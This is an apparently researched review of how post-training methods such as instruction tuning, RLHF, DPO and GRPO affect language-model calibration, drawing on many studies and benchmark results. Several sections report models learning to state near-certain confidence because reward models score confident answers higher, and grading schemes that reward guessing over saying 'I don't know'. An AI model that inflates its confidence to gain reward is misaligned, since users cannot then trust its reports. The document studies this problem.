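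The formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. At Anthropic's β of 0.001, it would multiply the odds of an answer that people prefer only 50.25% of the time (a reward advantage of 0.01) by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model at that optimum would be certain of almost everything. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's models, so their training almost certainly stopped far short of the optimum.

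### When one temperature can undo the change

Suppose the reward rises with the starting model's own log-probability, so that r(y) = c log π₀(y) for some positive constant c. This is plausible if annotators tend to prefer right answers and the reward model judges what is right from much the same knowledge as the language model. The exponential term becomes π₀(y) raised to the power c/β, and the optimum is

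π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β)

If the exponent is 2.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.279 and 0.101, which rescale to about 0.73 and 0.27. A temperature of 2.5 cancels the exponent and restores 0.6 and 0.4. Because the exponent is the same for every question, one temperature corrects the probabilities on all of them. This would account for Anthropic's result.

The repair is imperfect if the exponent varies by subject. If it is 2.5 for history and 1.5 for mathematics, and an analyst uses a temperature of 2 for both, a starting probability of 80% becomes 85% in history and 74% in mathematics. The average error is small, but the model is overconfident in history and underconfident in mathematics.

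A reward for confident wording is harder to undo. Suppose a model can word an answer either firmly ("It was 1852") or tentatively ("Possibly 1852"). The starting model chooses firm wording 90% of the time on questions it usually gets right and 30% of the time on questions it often gets wrong. The reward model then adds the same bonus for firm wording on every question, whether or not the answer is right, which multiplies the odds of firm wording by 21.

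| Question | Firm wording before | Odds before | Odds after | Firm wording after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 90% | 9 | 189 | 99.5% |
| Often wrong | 30% | 0.43 | 9 | 90% |

Changing the temperature can't restore the old figures. It divides the log odds by a positive number, so it can bring odds of 9 closer to 1 but never below 1. The model would still word its shaky answers firmly more than half the time. An analyst could subtract the bonus from the log odds, but only if its size were known and the same for every question.

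Anthropic's early reward model tended to favor fluent wrong answers, which makes this case realistic for written answers but not for single letters. A model's letter probabilities could therefore remain correctable with a single temperature while the confidence it expresses in words becomes unreliable in a way that no temperature can fix.

### Preference collapse

Even when the reward model captures people's preferences accurately, the RLHF optimum can differ greatly from those preferences because it multiplies them by the starting model's probabilities. Suppose the starting model finds one response 99 times as probable as another, but 60% of people prefer the less probable one. With β = 1, the odds for the first response become 99 × (0.4/0.6) = 66, so the trained model still chooses it over the other 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme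 case, in which the model practically ignores a minority view. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the bias.

They also checked whether such lopsided starting points occur in practice. For pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the relative probability of one response was very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so when two responses differ in length, one is often vastly more probable than the other.

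Their alternative rewards the model for the negative logarithm of its own probability, which removes the starting model from the optimum. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the reward model's preferences. Training OPT-1.3B this way made it write unreadable text, so they used the starting model to filter out improbable responses. With this filter, the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

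This result is about matching preferences, not accuracy. If 60% of people prefer a wrong answer, a model that matches their preferences perfectly will give that answer 60% of the time. The length effect also can't explain overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where every answer is one letter long.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that training on pairs of responses makes a model favor the winning response more strongly than people did. They argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 14% and 20% before any repair. The carry-over hypothesis is meant to explain this overconfidence, so these figures can't also serve as a test of it.

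Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to a test by comparing Mistral-7B with two models trained from it. The base model and a version with instruction tuning alone were both fairly well calibrated, while a version that had gone on to direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. Their theory can explain this, since instruction tuning on example answers uses log loss and direct preference optimization doesn't. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it doesn't rule it out. The wider set of post-trained models in the study was often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, but those models had been trained in many different ways.

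### Why calibrated base models still give wrong answers

A calibrated model can give many wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model has to. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and label a text valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid texts, they show that

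error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If the model has never seen the birthday, it cannot tell the right date from the others, and the classifier does little better than chance. The right-hand side is therefore close to one when δ is small.

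The training text states birthdays at a certain rate. Intuitively, a model that matches this rate has to state birthdays too, including those of people whose birthday it can't know. It could avoid stating wrong birthdays by always answering "I don't know", but it would then abstain far more often than the training text does, and δ would be large.

The expected number of such errors depends on how many facts the model has seen only once. Alan Turing used the share of examples that appear once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used this estimate to set a lower bound on the error rate, and the 2025 work adds prompts and abstentions. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction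 terms, which total about one percentage point with a billion training examples, leaving 19%, and about twelve points with a million.

The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text contains errors and states the same fact in different ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate.

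A more serious difficulty is that "calibrated" here means having a small δ, and a model with a small δ matches its training text, including how rarely that text says "I don't know." *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, concludes that a model which avoids hallucinating should be poorly calibrated in this sense, though it could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. If a model declines every question it can't answer and gets 90% of the rest right at 90% confidence, its δ may be large but its ECE is zero. A departure from the base model's probabilities is therefore not always a loss, and δ can't replace a comparison of confidence with accuracy.

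### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of tests works against this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with confidence c in its answer expects

c − L(1 − c)

from answering. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t).

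| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (right or wrong only) | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% (net score) | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

(The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers against a set of criteria, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer containing some false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests of hallucination won't help much while most of the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

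Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, which they call an explicit confidence target. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model scores higher under one penalty and a bold model under another, and neither is better overall. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do well at every threshold by answering if its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence as a number.

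The *Nature* version tests this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard scored higher for every model at every penalty. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the safeguard uses several model calls per question. When there was no penalty, it used the extra calls to choose the better of two answers instead.

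The ordinary answers are more informative about calibration. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, whereas a calibrated model that followed the instruction would have been right on more than 75% of the questions it chose to answer.

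*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) qualifies the claim that guessing always raises a model's expected score. On a multiple-choice test it does, since even a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing helps little unless the model has some idea of the answer, and a blind guess at a birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average. The paper also describes a more direct way that grading affects behavior than competition between developers. When developers use a test like GSM8K as the reward in reinforcement learning, any response without the right number earns zero, so training itself treats "I don't know" as a failure.

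The argument about grading shows which strategy earns a model the highest score. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different grading rules, so they can't tell how much of the guessing in released models comes from grading. Guessing also differs from miscalibration, since a model that answers every question could still accurately report low confidence in its guesses. But right-or-wrong grading doesn't score stated confidence, so training on it gives a model no incentive to keep that confidence accurate.

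## Experiments that isolate the training step responsible

Anthropic's comparison covered little besides reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's plots can't show which post-training step worsened calibration. Outside researchers have since tested open-weight models, and several measured calibration after each stage. They disagree about which stage is responsible, partly because they trained different models and measured different kinds of confidence.

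### Instruction tuning

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the loss to instruction tuning. The researchers tuned LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, separately on two datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 requests and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and the researchers used 11,000 pairs from it. They cut both datasets to the same size and trained for three passes through the data. They then measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

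Training all of the model's weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Training on OpenAssistant did less harm, and after one epoch the resulting model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA-7B, though its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. By contrast, longer pretraining mostly improved calibration on MMLU in Pythia, a family of base models with checkpoints released from throughout pretraining, even though accuracy barely changed.

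Instruction tuning can worsen calibration even though it uses the same log loss that favors calibration in pretraining, because log loss only favors matching the data a model is training on. If that data contains a single answer to each request, and the model sees it three times, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability close to one. Nothing in this objective keeps the model calibrated on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the similarity of Alpaca's responses worsens calibration further, although they describe this as mostly intuition.

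They then gave the Alpaca-tuned model three epochs of RLHF using PPO, with a reward model trained on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. ECE didn't rise significantly, and it didn't get worse with more epochs. However, they ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In their instruction-tuning runs, LoRA had limited the calibration damage from additional epochs to about 0.001, while full training made calibration visibly worse. The RLHF run therefore used a method that had done little damage before, on a model that had already lost much of its calibration. It shows that a small amount of RLHF can leave ECE unchanged, but not how heavier training would affect it.

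### Choosing an answer and choosing a format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated two things that affect a letter's probability. A model has to choose an option, but it also has to choose how to begin its reply, which might be with a letter or with something like "Let's think step by step". The probability of B is the product of the two:

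P(B) = P(B, given that the reply starts with a letter) × P(the reply starts with a letter)

Suppose a base model would start its answer to a multiple-choice question with a letter only 40% of the time, and would then pick B 70% of the time. The probability of B is 28%, so the model looks underconfident even if 70% is right. He and colleagues saw this pattern in Meta's Llama base models when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding five solved examples made the models much more likely to start with a letter, and they became well calibrated.

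The post-trained versions of these models, which have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, began their answers with a letter even without solved examples in the prompt. At every size, their average ECE over seven tests was higher than the base model's, and adding solved examples barely lowered it. Answer format alone therefore couldn't explain their overconfidence.

To find the cause, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a toy task, picking which of four options contained a given word. The model got about 70% right before training. Some runs used example answers and others used direct preference optimization (DPO). With each method, the team trained the model on the format alone, the choice of letter alone, or both. For example, both responses in a format-only DPO pair chose the same option, but the preferred one was "(A)" and the rejected one was "It's (A)". The team then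 measured calibration on MMLU, which is unrelated to the toy task.

Format-only training left accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model given solved examples. Training on the choice of letter made the model overconfident, with or without format training, and choice-only DPO had the largest effect.

Whether DPO harms calibration therefore depends on what distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Log loss doesn't guarantee calibration on other material, since supervised training on the toy letters also made the model overconfident on MMLU. A likely explanation is that the model learned to be nearly certain when choosing a letter and carried this over to harder questions. This is the clearest causal evidence on the subject, but it comes from one small model and an artificial task, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence in real systems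 arises this way.

He and colleagues also tracked confidence on MMLU through each stage of two real training sequences. In AlpacaFarm, which starts from the first Llama 7B and applies instruction tuning and then PPO, confidence rose throughout. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during instruction tuning and rose sharply during DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues later saw the same pattern in models built on Mistral 7B, using repeated sampling instead of letter probabilities. The two results shouldn't count as independent cases because they share a starting model.

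The study also qualifies Anthropic's finding that a temperature of 2.5 worked on three evaluations. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, 2.5 worked well overall, but the best temperature could differ greatly between tests. Only one method improved calibration on every test. It fitted a separate temperature for each one to bring the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. Post-training seems to have sharpened probabilities by different amounts on different material.

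### Preference training and stated confidence

In their 2025 work on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues tested four released models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. The ECE of each model's first choice was 14.22% for Vicuna-7B, 15.55% for Olmo 2 7B, 19.53% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tulu, and 20.10% for a version of Mistral 7B. On a separate set of science questions, ECE was between 8.5% and 13.3%.

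These figures overstate how badly calibrated preference-trained models usually are. The team deliberately chose models with notably poor calibration, and used Tulu partly because Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. They also classify Vicuna as an RLHF model, although its developers instruction-tuned it on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The lowest figure in the range therefore reflects instruction tuning more than preference training.

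Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (ICLR 2025), first tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a random confidence score to each, on a scale from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

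The reward models favored high confidence for bad responses as well as good ones, though this preference is reasonable only for good ones. Their training data rarely included confidence scores, so they may have treated "Confidence: 2" like any other sign of a poor answer. Whatever the cause, a language model trained on these rewards can get higher rewards by stating higher confidence without answering any better.

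The effect on the language models is less clear than the published summary suggests. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC relative to the instruction-tuned starting model. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons (six tests, each with and without written reasoning). When Mistral 7B answered directly, ECE rose on five of six tests, each time by less than 0.02.

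Accuracy explains much of this. On GSM8K with written reasoning, PPO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. In that case, ECE fell because accuracy rose, while average confidence barely changed.

Ordinary PPO training didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to evaluate. To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers repeated the training with the same reward model, but with 25% of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on the four multiple-choice tests, with direct answers. The last three columns show accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest average confidence the model could have stated.

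| Test | ECE before PPO | ECE after PPO | ECE after PPO with confidence prompts | Confidence before PPO | Confidence after PPO | Confidence after PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

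With confidence prompts, the results fit a model that claims near certainty about almost everything. Its AUROC on these tests was between 0.50 and 0.52, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This supports the proposed mechanism that, once training included confidence scores, a reward model that gave higher rewards for high scores trained the language model to produce them. The effect was much weaker in models whose training did not include confidence scores.

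The damage to discrimination was limited because discrimination was already weak before PPO, with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.61 on the same four tests. Leng and colleagues also propose changes to the reward that address the bias.

### The chat format

Post-training also changes how people prompt a model. Prompts to a released assistant normally use a chat template, which separates the user's words from the model's, while prompts to a base model don't. Comparing the two models can therefore mix the effects of training with those of the prompt.

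Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these effects in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by testing post-trained models on MMLU with and without the template. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
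| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027, so training caused most of the increase. The template accounted for about half of the increase in the two Llama models, but about a quarter or less in the Qwen and Gemma models. In all three families, the larger model lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one. Experiments on 7-billion-parameter models may therefore overestimate the loss in larger ones.

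The study describes this ECE as covering all four answer options, but the Gemma 3 4B figure seems to count only the model's first choice. That model was right 58% of the time. If it had put 100% on its first choice every time, its ECE would have been 0.21 counting all four options and 0.42 counting only the first choice. The reported 0.421 matches the first-choice calculation and implies that the model was close to certain of nearly every answer.

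The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question and one of its four options, placed in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message. They measured the model's confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively.

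Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would instead raise their confidence in answers attributed to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own earlier answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. That inference would be sound if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers tested all four options in turn, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers in its messages. Its confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as its own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

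The prompts also differed slightly in wording. When asking for percentages, one version referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". The size of the effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B gave percentages only 1.5 points higher for its own answers, while Qwen3 30B gave percentages 35.4 points higher. But the direction was the same on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also gave higher percentages, by 11.2 points, for answers presented as its own.

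Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the chat format. When a tester asks an assistant to rate the answer it has just given, the result reflects both training and format. Moving the answer into the user's message reduces overconfidence without changing the model, which would be unexpected if training alone caused the loss.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers now also use reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem. This isn't preference training, since no human or reward model judges the answer. But right-or-wrong rewards also favor certainty over calibration, and several 2026 studies tracked their effects during training.

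Most of these experiments used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and scores each against the group's average. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variation in its confidence from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that as GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math models more accurate, their discrimination (how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers) got steadily worse, and that no temperature adjustment could fully repair it.

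*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised training on the same base models. Both methods raised accuracy, and GRPO raised it more, but GRPO left the models overconfident. Supervised training gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar material. The researchers propose that this is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces. When they sampled 64 responses to each question, the confidence levels varied too little for training to select well-calibrated ones.

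Calibration also depends on the details of the training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predicted probabilities overconfident, while PPO and RLOO kept them well calibrated. The overconfidence came from a step in which GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and removing that step fixed it.

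A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an event happens with frequency q, the model predicts it with probability p, and the reward is the negative of the squared error, as in the Brier score. A prediction that is higher by a small amount d gains about 2(1 − p)d when the event happens and loses about 2pd when it doesn't. The average gain is

q × 2(1 − p)d − (1 − q) × 2pd = 2d(q − p)

which is zero when p equals q, so the model settles on the right probability. But the spread of scores within a group is also proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels both factors, and the average push becomes proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is positive whenever q is above one half, whatever the value of p, so training keeps pushing p toward 1. The normalization removes the very property that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

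PPO kept models calibrated in this experiment because the reward scored predictions against real outcomes. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, PPO made stated confidence nearly useless because the reward model gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence. We therefore can't infer what happened to calibration just from knowing that a developer used PPO.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning can also change where in a response confidence is useful. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One learned from a stronger model's written solutions, one used GRPO, and one used on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model guides the student's own attempts token by token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were,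 which captures discrimination but not calibration.

Before any reasoning, the starting model's confidence separated problems it could solve from those it couldn't with an average AUROC of 0.594. After GRPO this fell to 0.320, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to get wrong. After reasoning, the pattern reversed. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident 10% and took a majority vote. This raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% with all the solutions to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy by about five points for the other two models. Measuring confidence only before or only after reasoning would miss this reversal.

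### Which disagreements remain

Some of the apparent conflicts come from different uses of the word "confidence". Zhu and colleagues read token probabilities, while Leng and colleagues asked models to state a number. Stated confidence is often poorly calibrated from the start. In the base models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, average ECE on MMLU was 0.06 from letter probabilities but 0.39 from stated percentages. The percentages cover every option, including wrong ones the model wouldn't have chosen, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to come from that alone.

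Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that "instruction tuning" is the main source of miscalibration, but they compared base models with finished releases, which had usually also gone through preference training and other reinforcement learning. Their result points to post-training as a whole and doesn't support the more specific claim by Zhu and colleagues about instruction tuning on example answers.

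Whether instruction tuning alone harms calibration remains unclear. It did in the first Llama 7B, in both studies that followed that model through training, but not in Mistral 7B. The two models were also trained on different example answers, and probably for different lengths of time. No study here gave both models the same examples, so the difference could come from the base model or the training. Narrower, more repetitive examples seem likely to do more damage, but only the comparison of Alpaca and OpenAssistant tests this, and those two datasets differ in many ways besides diversity.

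The findings conflict most on PPO. He et al. found that confidence on MMLU kept rising when AlpacaFarm applied PPO to an instruction-tuned Llama 7B. Zhu et al. applied PPO to another instruction-tuned Llama 7B and found no significant change in ECE on MMLU. The use of LoRA is the most likely explanation, but the reward data and prompts also differed. Confidence can also rise without changing ECE if accuracy rises with it.

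Xiao and colleagues found the official Llama 3.1 8B decently calibrated, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for its post-trained version with the chat template. That is within the range Xiao's team reported for models it had chosen as examples of poor calibration. Xiao's team gave no figure for the official model in its main comparison and didn't make clear whether it meant the base or the post-trained version. If it tested the base model, the two results agree.

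## Tests that ask released models how confident they are

Researchers can read the probability an open-weight model gives each answer letter, but developers seldom publish token probabilities for the products most people use. Testers of those products usually ask for a percentage instead, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. Both methods measure how well calibrated the finished product is, but not how much calibration the model lost in preference training, because nobody outside the company can run the same test on the base model.

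### Asking for a number and asking again

OpenAI used both methods in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues later used to test stated scoring rules. For the first method, the team asked the model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 bins of equal width and plotted accuracy against stated confidence.

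For the second method, they asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues later did much the same with 50 answers. At a temperature near 0, a model would give almost the same answer every time and so look certain of everything.

The team compared GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with their smaller versions. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right by a wide margin. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. When the team asked each question 100 times, accuracy also rose with how often a model repeated an answer, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. By this measure o1-preview was close to calibrated, although it was overconfident when asked to state its confidence.

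That good result may come partly from how the team grouped answers. They matched the text exactly, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" would count as different answers. This lowers the frequency of the top answer, which would offset some overconfidence by accident.

OpenAI's method of collecting the questions has the opposite effect. Question writers saw four answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one was wrong. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, this filter removes the 90 it got right and keeps the 10 it got wrong, so the model is 90% confident on the remaining questions and never right. The actual distortion is smaller, because real answers vary between attempts and the tested models weren't identical to the ones used for filtering. But any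 test built from a model's failures will make that model and closely related models look overconfident.

These models are now two years old, but other testers have adopted the SimpleQA prompt. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) followed the same procedure with Chinese questions and found that every model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each larger model was better calibrated.

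### How much the wording matters

The most detailed comparison of prompts is in an even older paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). They tested five post-trained models on trivia questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. As a baseline, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. They used another language model to group answers by meaning, which avoids the exact-match problem.

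The researchers then asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. In another version, they asked for four different guesses, with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The table shows the ECE averaged over the three tests.

| Model | Ten sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
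| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

In every model, asking for four guesses instead of one reduced the error more than switching from sampling to a stated number did. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after they consider the opposite of what they believe. Having the models reason step by step before answering didn't noticeably help. Asking GPT-3.5 for the answer first and the probability in a second message raised the ECE on all three tests, for example from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. This fits the later finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own earlier message.

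Phrases worked about as well as numbers. The models chose from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing the survey values with the model's accuracy when it used each phrase, measured on separate questions from the same test. This cut GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082. GPT-4's choice of phrase was informative, but the survey probabilities didn't match its accuracy.

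Tian and colleagues sampled the Claude models at their default setting, which discards the least probable tokens. The ten sampled answers therefore agree more often than they would under the models' full probabilities, which probably overstates the sampling method's calibration error for Claude. Their definition of ECE also leaves unclear whether they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their figures are safer for comparing methods within the study than for comparing it with other studies.

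### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest published series of calibration errors for frontier models comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's SimpleQA setup, asking each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, graded the answers.

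Their measure is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares each bin's gap before averaging and then takes the square root. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same formula:

RMS error = √( sum over bins b of [n(b) / N] × (accuracy(b) − confidence(b))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A model with a gap of 0.20 on half its answers and none on the rest has an ECE of 0.10 and an RMS error of 0.14. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, so HLE's figures look somewhat worse than an ECE would.

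In the first results, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence must have been between about 82% and 92%.

A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy. The table includes this figure alongside the published ones for comparison. The names and scores for the 2026 models come from Wikipedia's copies of Scale's results, in the May 2026 version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam* and, for GPT-5 Pro, the February version.

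| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

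Calibration error fell by roughly half between early 2025 and spring 2026, but much of the fall came from higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is close to that of a model that claims certainty about every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate but had a much lower error, so it must have lowered its confidence more on the questions it couldn't answer.

As of late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error was 20%, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. That is well under half the error it would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence. Five models with similar accuracies, between 19% and 22%, had calibration errors ranging from 34% to 72%. Some newer entries, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 (46.1% accuracy), list no calibration error.

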